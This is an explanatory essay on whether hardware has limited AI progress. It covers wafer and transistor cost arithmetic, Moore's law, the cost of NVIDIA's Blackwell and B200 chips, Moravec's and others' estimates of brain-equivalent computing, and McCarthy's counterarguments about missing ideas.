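# Cheap Transistors and AI: Is Hardware the Constraint on Progress?

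## How wafers make transistors cheap, and what a binding constraint is

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on chips, methods that turn computation into useful behaviour, data to learn from, and money. For almost as long as the field has existed, researchers have argued about which of these holds it back. Chipmakers have put more and more transistors on each slice of silicon for sixty years, and some AI researchers expected the falling price of computation to determine when machines would think. Others thought computers were already fast enough and the field lacked ideas, knowledge or data. A more recent view is that progress is limited by how many advanced chips factories can make and how much companies can spend on them.

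The hope that cheap transistors would bring thinking machines is older than the microchip. In May 1954 Texas Instruments announced the first commercial silicon transistors, at $2.50 each. In its press release, reproduced in the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 10th*, the company declared that electronic "brains" to rival the human one "came much closer to reality today".

### Printing switches

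A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. Enough of these switches, wired together, can add, compare and store numbers. At first, people bought them one at a time. In *How Much Did Early Transistors Cost?*, Courtland cites the engineer Carver Mead's recollection that Caltech students paid about a dollar apiece around 1960, or some $8 in today's money.

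The integrated circuit, or chip, ended that piecework by putting many transistors and their wiring on one bit of silicon. Silicon reaches the factory as a cylinder. Workers slice it into round wafers, 20 to 30 cm across by the account of SIGARCH (2019), a society of computer architects. A machine then shines light through a stencil onto the chemically treated surface, and the factory repeats this with fresh stencils until many layers have built up, as Spicer explains in *The Biggest Chip In the World* (2022). Finally a saw cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies, each of which becomes a chip. (The company Cerebras skips the cutting and sells nearly the whole wafer as one chip.)

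The factory pays for the wafer and for each pass through the machines, not for each transistor. Fitting twice as many transistors into the same area therefore cuts the cost of each by about half, provided the finer pattern doesn't need more expensive machines. Some dies don't work because of a flaw, such as a speck of dust or a broken wire. The share that work is called the yield, and the cost of the failed dies is added to that of the working ones.

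### Moore's two papers

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains why chips aren't made enormous even though printing more transistors costs so little. A chip with very few components wastes its silicon and its package, so adding components at first cuts the cost of each almost in proportion. But every added component is one more thing that can fail, and past some point the falling yield outweighs the saving. Each year's technology therefore has a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost per component.

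Suppose a chip costs $10 to make and package whether or not it works. Each component has a 2% chance of being faulty, and one faulty component ruins the chip. With 10 components, 82% of chips work, and each component on a working chip costs $1.22. With 50 components, only 36% work, but the cost per component falls to 55 cents. With 150, fewer than 5% work and the cost rises to $1.38. The cheapest size is about 50 components. If engineers cut the fault rate to 0.1%, the cheapest size rises to about 1,000 components, at under 3 cents each.

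The fault rates in that example reproduce Moore's numbers for the cheapest size: 50 components in 1965 and about 1,000 expected by 1970. He thought a component would cost a tenth as much by then. The cheapest size had roughly doubled every year, so he extended the trend to 65,000 components in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964. But he did check that 65,000 components would fit in a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were then an inch or more across.

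Moore forecast the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, which need not be the most complex chip anyone could build. Moore (1995) later explained that the most complex chips of any year do not go far past that number because the cost per component rises steeply beyond it.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth into three sources. The number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device" advances, such as wasting less of the surface on insulation and wiring. These advances had contributed more than either of the other two sources, but they were running out. The newest memory design already packed its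 parts almost as tightly as possible, and Moore allowed for only another factor of four. Without further advances of this kind, he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

That slower rate is what most people now call Moore's law. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, traces the 18-month doubling that people also quote to memory chips, where a new generation with four times the capacity arrived every three years. Intel's *Press Kit* gives the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The limit on cost matters because doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't make each one cheaper if the chip's price also doubles.

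### The cost of one transistor

The whole calculation fits on a line:

cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (dies per wafer × yield × transistors per die)

NVIDIA's Blackwell, a processor for AI work, has 208 billion transistors by NVIDIA's count. They are on two dies, with 104 billion on each, according to The Next Platform. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes it, does not publish its wafer prices or yields, so the other inputs are estimates. The research group Epoch AI assumes $17,000 for a 300 mm wafer, dies of about 800 square millimetres, and a yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%.

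A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, which would be enough for 88 such dies if rectangles could fill a circle. Course slides from UMBC, a university in Maryland, give a standard correction for the space lost at the edge, which is to subtract from that count π times the wafer's diameter divided by the square root of twice the die's area. This removes about 24 dies and leaves 64 whole ones, of which about 38 work at 60% yield. Each working die then costs $17,000 ÷ (64 × 0.6), or $443, and a billion transistors cost $4.26, about four billionths of a dollar each. Mead's $8 is nearly two billion times as much, although his students' dollar also covered the transistor's casing and the $4.26 covers only bare silicon.

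Changing one input at a time shows what each contributes.

| Case | Working dies per wafer | Cost per working die | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell die as above | 38.4 | $443 | $4.26 |
| Yield of 40% | 25.6 | $664 | $6.39 |
| 168 billion transistors per die | 38.4 | $443 | $2.64 |
| 150 mm wafer at a quarter of the price | 6 | $708 | $6.81 |

Rubin, Blackwell's successor, is a real example of the denser die in the third case. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) reports NVIDIA's figure of 336 billion transistors, again on two dies of about 800 square millimetres, so the entire gain comes from density. But denser wafers cost more, which the table leaves out. In a later set of estimates, Epoch AI puts a wafer at $20,000 for the 3 nm process node (a node is a generation of chipmaking technology) and $18,500 for 4 nm. Where wafer prices rise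 as fast as density, cost per transistor stops falling, and Flamm was already finding signs of a slowdown in 2018.

Doubling a wafer's diameter quadruples its area, and it can raise the number of large dies per wafer more than sixfold, for example from 10 to 64, because a smaller share of the wafer is wasted at the edge. The bigger saving over the years came from processing. A larger wafer goes through the same steps as a small one, and the cost of those steps grows more slowly than the area. According to Flamm, each new wafer size brought the cost per square centimetre back down, while each new node otherwise pushed it up. The last time this happened was the move to 300 mm wafers around 2002. Intel's manufacturing chief expected a move to 450 mm by the 22 nm node, but it never happened.

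Yield depends heavily on die size, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. The textbook supplement *In More Depth* gives the formula yield = 1 ÷ (1 + defects per area × die area ÷ 2)². By this formula, a 60% yield on an 800 square millimetre die implies about 0.07 defects per square centimetre, and the same factory would get a 93% yield on a die an eighth of the size. The penalty for size was larger when factories were dirtier. In a table of 1994 chips from lecture notes by Baas, the PowerPC 601 had almost three times the area of Intel's 386DX but cost thirteen times as much per working die, $53 against $4, partly because only 28% of its dies worked.

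*In More Depth* shows how density, wafer size and yield changed for memory chips from 1980 to 1992. Capacity per chip rose 256-fold while the die grew sixfold, so density rose about 42-fold. Wafers grew from 5 to 8 inches across, which gave them 2.56 times the area. Yield was 48% in both years. As a result, a wafer in 1992 held about 108 times as many working bits, mostly because of the higher density. To keep yield the same on dies six times larger, factories had to cut defects per square centimetre about sixfold.

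In Flamm's stylised history, each new node made the smallest features 30% narrower, which halved the area of a transistor, while the cost of processing a given area stayed nearly flat. The cost per transistor therefore halved with each node. New nodes came every three years until the mid-1990s, which implies that the cost fell 21% a year, and every two years from then until 2014, which implies a fall of almost 30% a year.

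### From transistors to compute

AI developers want transistors for the arithmetic they can do. "Compute" means the amount of that arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it can do per second, and a "petaflops" is a speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

A developer trains a model by passing large amounts of data through it to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. The European Commission's guidelines on AI models (2025) list two ways to estimate training compute, from the model's architecture or from the hardware. PPC Land quotes an example that fits the rule of thumb,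 in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their running time and speed. Training another model in the guidelines took 370,000 chip-hours and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 490 trillion operations per second on each chip. BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) explains that European law now presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

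Running a trained model, called inference, takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The 3.8-billion-parameter model would therefore have to process about ten trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as training. Inference also strains a different part of the hardware than training does. NVIDIA describes generating text token by token as limited by memory, because the chip must keep fetching the model's parameters and often waits for them.

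Compute can also grow faster than the number of transistors. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports that Rubin has five times Blackwell's speed on 4-bit numbers with only 1.6 times the transistors. The rest of the gain comes from design, including arithmetic units that take in twice as much data per clock cycle. Buyers therefore look at performance per dollar, the operations per second that a dollar of chips provides, which can improve even when the cost of a transistor stays the same.

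Software progress means that training a model to a given level of performance takes less compute over time, through better algorithms or better data. If one lab needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some test score and another reaches it a year later with 3 × 10²⁴, software progress was threefold. For anyone aiming at that score, this helps as much as tripling the number of chips.

### When one input binds

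In that last example, compute and methods substitute for each other. A lab with 10 units of compute and methods three times as efficient as last year's can do what would have taken 30 units last year. Doubling either its chips or the efficiency of its methods would raise that to 60. Neither input limits the lab more than the other, though one may be easier to get.

Suppose a factory assembles AI chips, each from two logic dies (the dies that calculate) and eight stacks of memory. With 100 dies and 240 stacks, it can finish 30 chips and have 40 dies left over. Eight more stacks would let it make another chip, while a thousand more dies would add none. Memory is therefore the binding constraint, which is the input where a little more would speed progress most, while more of the others would do little. Memory would stop being the binding constraint once the factory had 160 more stacks, enough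 to make 50 chips and use up all the dies.

Something close to this happened in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of its capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to logic, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Packaging capacity was almost fully used at the start of the year but became easier to get as TSMC expanded, while memory grew scarcer in the second half.

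Much of the argument over AI is about which of the two pictures fits compute and ideas. If a good enough idea can always make up for missing chips, a shortage of chips only slows progress. If researchers can find and test good ideas only on large machines, a shortage of chips also becomes a shortage of ideas. If AI lacks some insight that no amount of calculation can replace, extra chips won't help, just as the 40 dies in the drawer don't.

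### Price, quantity and budget

"Hardware is the constraint" can mean that a unit of hardware costs too much, that factories cannot make enough units, or that nobody will pay for as many units as the job needs. A buyer gets as many chips as the budget covers at the going price or as many as are for sale, whichever is fewer.

Cheaper transistors would currently have only a small effect on the price of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes less than 15% of the B200's production cost to the logic dies, compared with $2,900 for memory and $1,100 for packaging. It also puts NVIDIA's gross margin at about 80%, which implies a selling price near $32,000, consistent with the $30,000 to $40,000 that Tom's Hardware reported from NVIDIA's chief executive. By the figures above, the two dies cost about $885. Halving the cost of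 every transistor on them would save about $440, or 7% of the production cost and little more than 1% of the selling price.

At $32,000 a chip, $1 billion buys about 31,000 chips. A buyer who wants ten times as many can wait for the price to fall by 90% or raise the budget to $10 billion, and the budget can change much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts of thinking machines on the computing power that a fixed sum would buy, so they are of little use when the sum itself multiplies. But if memory makers can supply only enough for 20,000 chips, neither a lower price nor a larger budget will get the buyer more than that until someone builds another factory.

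## The case that computing power was what AI lacked

In the mid-1970s Hans Moravec, a student at Stanford, was working on a vehicle that would use a television camera to find its way around obstacles. His program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often had to process tens of pictures to learn whether a change had helped (Moravec 1978, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*). He couldn't reasonably try some of his ideas because they would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower. He concluded that computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow for the things people do without effort, such as seeing. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs (Moravec 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*).

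### Enough power to fly

*The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) begins with animals because evolution produced intelligence more than once. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people resembled a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves. Yet an octopus in a Jacques Cousteau film worked out how to pull the cork from a bowl and eat the lobster inside. Crows and ravens became clever using parts of the brain that mammals lack. Moravec reasoned that if evolution produced intelligence several times by trial and error, engineers should be able to produce it too.

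Moravec then compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it. Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft had too little power for their weight, which made flight extremely difficult. With enough power, Moravec wrote, even a shingle will fly, and engineers can learn aerodynamics from bad aeroplanes that at least leave the ground. He thought AI researchers were in Langley's position. They knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems but had no machine that could run them, so they spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation, which might not exist. On faster machines they could have tried rival schemes and kept whatever worked.

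In this argument, ideas still matter, but they come sooner to people who can run experiments. Its weakness is that it assumes the brute-force solutions were already known. That was true of chess, where a program can search through more moves, but it is much less clear for common sense. Nobody in 1976 had a common-sense program that would have become intelligent if run a million times faster.

### A million PDP-10s

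Moravec estimated the size of the gap twice, each time against the PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories.

Moravec based his first estimate on vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million points. Nerve cells near the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, perform simple operations on that picture, such as picking out edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer that performs one such operation, and the eye handles about ten pictures a second. If the cortex does as much computing for its thickness as that layer does, the visual system performs 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 of these operations a second. A PDP-10 running carefully written code took 160 seconds to perform one, so the visual system was 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times as fast. Moravec cut this to 100,000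 because a flexible computer could skip some of the work.

For the whole brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons and treated each as a switch that is either firing or not and can change state 1,000 times a second. That gives 4 × 10¹³ bits per second. He put the PDP-10 at about 8.5 × 10⁶ bits per second, after discounting sequences of instructions that lead to the same result. The ratio is nearly five million, which he rounded to "about a million".

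The comparison based on neuron count favors the brain, however, because Moravec counted all of the brain's switches but only the instructions the PDP-10 carries out. He pointed out that a processor with 100,000 switching devices, each able to change state in 100 billionths of a second, has a potential of 10¹² bits per second, only 40 times less than his estimate for the brain. In the 1978 version he added that the parts of perhaps a single PDP-10, rewired for the job, could do the work of the visual system. Most of the millionfold gap therefore came from how engineers arranged the switches, and only a small part came from having too few. He still thought it was easier to wait for faster general-purpose machines than to design a special one.

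Moravec's last step was to estimate the price. His curve started with transistors at $100 in 1950 and $1 in 1960, and ended with memory at a tenth of a cent per bit in 1975. Counting gains in speed and reliability, he concluded that the price of computing fell tenfold every five years. By his estimate, $1,000 in 1976 bought the parts for a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million dollars bought the parts for a thousand. He wanted a million of these computers, the equivalent of a human brain, for the same money. At the usual rate, that thousandfold fall in price would take fifteen years. He shortened it to ten, or until about 1986, by assuming that the spread of microprocessors would cut prices 100-fold in the first five years.

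### Other attempts to price a brain

In his 1981 article *New Computer Architectures and Their Relationship to Physics*, Hillis also blamed the machines, calling AI "a field limited by its tools". A typical program knew a few hundred facts and took minutes to make decisions that should take seconds. With a few million facts, it would have taken years. Hillis proposed the Connection Machine, in which a very large number of small processors, each with its own memory, would work at the same time. Integrated circuits had made it affordable to build millions of these processors. He did not say what a machine the size of a brain would cost.

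Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist at New York University, estimated the brain's computing rate in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 special issue of the American journal *Daedalus*. He assumed 100 billion neurons, each with up to about 10,000 incoming connections. Updating every connection 100 times a second takes roughly 10 million operations a second per neuron, or as many as 10¹⁸ a second for the whole brain. He warned that his estimates were uncertain by a factor of about 100. He also thought a far lower rate might be enough if anyone discovered what all this activity accomplishes.

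David Waltz, who was working with the Connection Machine, used Schwartz's estimates to predict when $20 million would buy hardware to match a human brain. Five Connection Machines, at about $4 million each, would have been four million times too slow. If speed rose a thousandfold every ten years, the goal of a US military research programme, $20 million would buy enough processing power by 2012. Memory would take longer. Enough to match a brain cost about $20 trillion at 1988 prices, but the price of memory had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years, and on that trend the same amount would cost $20 million around 2017. Waltz thought the hardware "may be the easiest part". He expected the software to take well beyond 2017, and he noted that a finished machine might need as long as a human child to learn, perhaps twenty years, and that it might take more than one attempt.

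In January 1990 the programmer John Nagle posted *Building a brain, revisited* to an internet discussion group, listing the hardware needed to reach Moravec's latest figure of 10¹⁴ bits per second (Nagle, 1990). The machine would need 8,192 new Motorola chips, each capable of 200 million operations a second and each with memory and a support chip, and would cost about $32 million. Nagle agreed that nobody had any idea how to program such a machine to be intelligent.

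Waltz, Nagle and Moravec all based their calculations on the prices of finished parts or machines, not on the cost of a wafer. Waltz did mention that new chips are expensive because few of them work, and he expected processors to fall in price as memory had.

These later prices allow a rough check on Moravec's 1976 forecast, although the three men counted bits slightly differently. He had forecast that $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s by 1986. For each $1 million, the Connection Machine delivered about 100,000, and Nagle's design would have delivered about 370,000. With prices falling tenfold every five years, both figures would have reached a million in 1992 or 1993. The sudden plunge in prices didn't come, but Moravec's steady curve, which reached a million in 1991, was nearly right.

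### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec kept revising his forecast. In 2004 he remembered his plan of the 1970s as a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars, though the figure in the 1976 essay is a million. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected such a project. He redid the estimate for his book *Mind Children* (1988), starting from the retina. In *The Universal Robot* he wrote that matching a retina takes a billion computations a second, which was the power of a Cray 2, one of the fastest supercomputers of the time. Scaling by the number of neurons, he estimated that the whole brain would take ten thousand Crays. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose another tenfold.

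| Text | Operations per second to match a brain | Basis | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 10¹² (a million PDP-10s) | Visual cortex and neuron switching | $1 million by about 1986 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | $10 million before 2010, $1,000 by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled up by volume | $1,000 before 2030 |

The estimate of the computing power needed rose a hundredfold in 22 years, which accounts for ten years of delay on Moravec's curve. Assuming a $1,000 machine instead of a $1 million one accounts for another fifteen. Moravec also expected intelligence to arrive later than the hardware. *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date when machines of this power will start to rival people.

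Moravec also had an explanation for AI's lack of progress since 1960. Between 1960 and 1990, the power of computers in general grew a hundred thousandfold, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), according to Moravec (1998) in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* The power available to each program stayed flat because AI researchers moved to cheaper machines. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) writes that they used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. As computing became cheaper, the field bought more machines for more people instead of more power for each program.

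Moravec's evidence that a lack of computing power held AI back comes from the 1990s, when individual AI programs began to get more power every year, reaching about 500 MIPS by 1998. Robots could barely follow a white line at 1 MIPS, but could follow roads at 100. Programs for reading print relied on hand-made detectors for the parts of letters at 10 MIPS, but past 100 MIPS they learned the shapes from examples.

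Moravec's other example is computer chess. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the thirty years, for the publicity, and the programs went from hopeless in the 1950s to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. He attributes this to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, careful scoring of positions, and "especially" a ten-million-fold increase in the number of lines of play a machine could examine.

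Chess is the case most favourable to Moravec, though, because its rules are fixed and a known method turns speed directly into better play. The gains of the 1990s also had more than one cause. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser he cites, needed fast hardware, but it also learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers. The same gains could therefore also be cited as evidence that AI had lacked data.

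In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations a second. This reached Moravec's 1988 estimate for a whole human brain, six years earlier and at a lower price than he had forecast. No thinking machine resulted, but nobody was using the computer to build one. At about that time Moravec's own robots ran on roughly a billion operations a second, which he estimated to be the brainpower of a guppy. He had anticipated this gap in 1998, when he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to make one artificial human when there were millions of real ones. He expected AI to have to wait until the power cost about $1,000.

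### Does $1,000 buy a brain?

Moravec's 1998 forecast is the easiest to test because its target is a number. A robot's vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec expected home computers to have that power before 2030.

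Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each one, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the close match as support for the estimate. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction. If the brain were 100 times as powerful as he estimated, the result could be explained equally well by Kasparov applying one part in 3,000 of his brainpower.

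Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought, on average, about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, a unit that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For the 16-bit numbers common in AI, $1,000 therefore bought 8.75 × 10¹³ operations per second (1.4 × 10¹⁵ divided by 16), or 88% of Moravec's target. Epoch AI finds that computing power per dollar has been growing by about 49% a year, which would close the gap in four months. Consumer prices have also roughly doubled since 1998, so Moravec's $1,000 is about $2,000 today, which was already enough to reach the target. By this calculation, Moravec's prediction came true about four years early.

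In practice the match is looser. Moravec's example of an instruction was adding two ten-digit numbers, which takes more than 32 bits. At 32 bits the same $1,000 buys only 4.4 × 10¹³ operations per second, and AI chips slow down more on long numbers than dividing by the number of bits suggests. Epoch AI's figure is a peak speed from specification sheets, which real programs do not reach. It also covers only the chip, not the server around it, and nobody can buy $1,000 worth, since one NVIDIA B200 sells for about $32,000, as worked out earlier. Google's TPU v6e does better, at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per dollar, but that figure is based on what Google pays its suppliers. Moravec also wanted a byte of memory for every instruction per second, or 100 terabytes, and that much working memory still costs far more than $1,000.

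The price of arithmetic fell about as far as he expected, but the cheap arithmetic is in data centres, not in the home. Waltz's forecast was somewhat less accurate. His $20 million is worth about $55 million today, and at the end of 2025 that sum bought roughly the processing power he had hoped for by 2012.

### How far off the brain estimate could be

Reaching 10¹⁴ matters only if that estimate is about right. In 1988 Moravec's published figure was 10¹³, while Schwartz's was as high as 10¹⁸, which is 100,000 times larger.

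The most thorough attempt to narrow this down is a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to make the estimate. One adds up what the brain's mechanisms do, as Schwartz did. Another starts with a part of the brain whose job machines can already do and scales up, as Moravec did. The other two start from the brain's energy use and from the communication between its neurons. His best guess was about 10¹⁵ operations per second, ten times Moravec's figure, with a high-end estimate of 10²². According to Coefficient Giving's summary, existing computers, from a $10,000 chip to a $1 billion supercomputer, already covered the estimates he found most plausible, but speed is not the only requirement, and memory could be a constraint too.

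The blog Abstract Factory (2003) argues that Moravec's later estimates don't depend on what a neuron is, so the common objection that real neurons are far more complicated than switches doesn't apply to them. Moravec started from what a whole piece of nervous tissue accomplishes and estimated how much computing would do the same job. He made a similar point in 1998. His figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he agreed was probably too few to simulate one, but he was estimating the computing needed for efficient programs that imitate the combined work of about a thousand neurons.

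The reply is a good one for the retina, but it doesn't address the step from the retina to the rest of the brain. The rest of the brain is a hundred thousand times larger and does things that no program could do in 1998, so there was no program to compare it with. Moravec called this step "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*.

Steady growth in performance per dollar makes such errors matter less than they seem to. At 49% a year, it rises tenfold in about six years. If the brain needs Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, Moravec's date slips by six years, and if it needs Schwartz's 10¹⁸, the date slips by 23. Forecasters who use this method can therefore tolerate very uncertain estimates of the brain's computing power. But the high-end figure of 10²² would mean a delay of 46 years, and all these delays assume that the price of computing keeps falling at the same rate.

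### The cost of training

Moravec's $1,000 was the price of a machine that could run a mind. But a mind has to be trained before it can run, and for today's AI models, training takes vastly more compute than running. The 3.8-billion-parameter model described earlier needs about 7.6 billion operations to produce a token. At full speed, a machine with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second could produce about 13,000 tokens per second with this model, but would take 24 years to train it.

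Moravec expected big computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the machine in a robot, to do the training and copy the results into every robot. One such computer would need about three years for a training run at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Finishing in three months would take nearly 13,000 times the computing power he estimated for a human brain. At late-2025 prices, the chips would cost about $15 million if they ran at full speed, and more in practice.

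When AI arrives therefore depends on when somebody pays for the training, not on when $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing. Moravec dismissed the idea of spending $20 million on one artificial human, yet he observed in the same paper that a trained program can be copied from machine to machine. If copies cost almost nothing, the $20 million pays for as many artificial humans as there are machines to run them, and nobody needs to wait for home computers to catch up.

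In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that could transform the economy, and used this to forecast when one would arrive. She took several reference points from biology. The lowest started from the computation a brain does while growing up, which is 10²⁴ operations at 10¹⁵ per second for about a billion seconds, or 32 years. The highest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. She weighted these possibilities, added forecasts of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets, and arrived at a median date of around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to around 2040. Her lowest and highest reference points differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, far more than estimates of the brain's speed do.

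### From brains to scaling

The modern version of the case relies little on comparisons with the brain. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued from the history of the field. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but these programs were later overtaken by general methods based on search and learning, which could use ever cheaper computation. Sutton's history is close to Moravec's, but he used it to advise researchers to look for methods that keep improving as computation grows, since a faster computer does little for a program that cannot use the extra power.

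In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as compute increased, with each tenfold increase cutting the error by about the same proportion. A developer could measure the curve on small models and extend it to large ones without estimating what a brain does. The curve predicts how well a model will guess the next word, but not when it will be able to do a particular job.

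Some people still hold this view. The AI researcher Samuel Albanie has called it "the compute theory of everything" in an essay that draws on Moravec's texts of 1976 and 1998, according to *The Compute Theory of Everything* in the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalls in a remark quoted by Willison (2024) that around 2011 progress seemed to depend mainly on better algorithms. If someone had offered him a computer ten times bigger, he isn't sure what he would have used it for. He later saw in the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that a system could get better at a wide range of practical tasks simply by being larger. Better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity", although he added that this might not last forever. By 2024 he would have known exactly what to do with the bigger computer, and would have asked for more.

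This is one researcher's memory, but it counts against the simplest form of Moravec's case. By 2011 the long freeze at 1 MIPS had been over for two decades, and Karpathy still felt short of ideas. Compute was not the binding constraint for him until someone found a method that could use more of it. Moravec, by contrast, already had a list of experiments in the 1970s that needed a faster machine. Neither man's experience shows whether any of those experiments would have led to a method like GPT-3's.

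## The case that ideas are what is missing

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing proposed what people now call the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing thought that building a machine to do well at this was "mainly" a problem of programming. Parts of the computers of his day already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, so he thought computers probably needed more memory but no more speed. He would have been surprised if the test took more than 10⁹ bits, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The techniques of 1950 could provide about 10⁷.

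Turing wrote about a thousand bits of program a day. He calculated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish programming a machine to play the imitation game, if they never had to discard any work. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a much simpler program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. An experimenter would see how well one such program learned, then try another.

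Machines have since passed the test, but they needed far more hardware than Turing expected. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that interrogators took Meta's Llama 3.1 for the human in 56% of five-minute conversations. At 16 bits each, its 405 billion parameters take up about 6,500 times the memory Turing thought sufficient. The computer he used at Manchester carried out fewer than a thousand instructions a second and would have needed more than 25 years to produce each token. Later models do more with fewer parameters, but Turing's 10⁹ bits would hold only about 60 million parameters at that precision. His guess about method was better, since developers now train these programs instead of coding their knowledge by hand.

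### McCarthy's comments on Moravec

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, blamed the field's slow progress on wrong ideas about method in his 1975 memo *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*. He thought researchers should first work out what a machine has to know about the world and how to represent it, and only then how it should search for solutions. He also thought understanding intelligence was about as hard as designing an artificial animal from its DNA. Moravec remembers him joking that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

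Moravec dated his essay on raw power 12 May 1976. By 29 May McCarthy had written a page of objections, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted Moravec's conclusions in general. Moravec had asked for a millionfold increase in computing power, but McCarthy saw no guarantee that the current ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, on machines a billion times as powerful. He also thought that existing computers, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase.

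These three opinions are compatible. McCarthy thought AI needed the right idea, however powerful the computer, and that existing computers would be enough to run it. A moderately good idea might still work on a much faster machine years before anyone found an idea good enough for a PDP-10. So McCarthy and Moravec disagreed more about whether the field already knew what to run on faster computers than about whether those computers would help. McCarthy called Moravec's sentence about known brute-force solutions "simply false", but Moravec kept it in his 1978 version.

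McCarthy also rejected Moravec's argument that, because nervous systems have been successful, networks of neurons must be a very good way to produce complex behaviour. He replied that evolution cannot reach every possible design, so the fact that all complex animals have neurons doesn't show that machines need anything like them.

### One picture in two days

McCarthy's best objection used Moravec's own figures. By those figures, a PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for each of the thousand or so simple operations that the visual system performs on a picture of a million points, or 160,000 seconds in total, a little under two days. On the KL-10, a newer model, McCarthy expected 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time. If speed were all he lacked, he should have been able to get a computer to understand one photograph by leaving it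 running over a weekend.

Nobody could do this, because nobody knew which thousand operations to perform. A correct program takes longer on slow hardware, but it still gives the right answer eventually.

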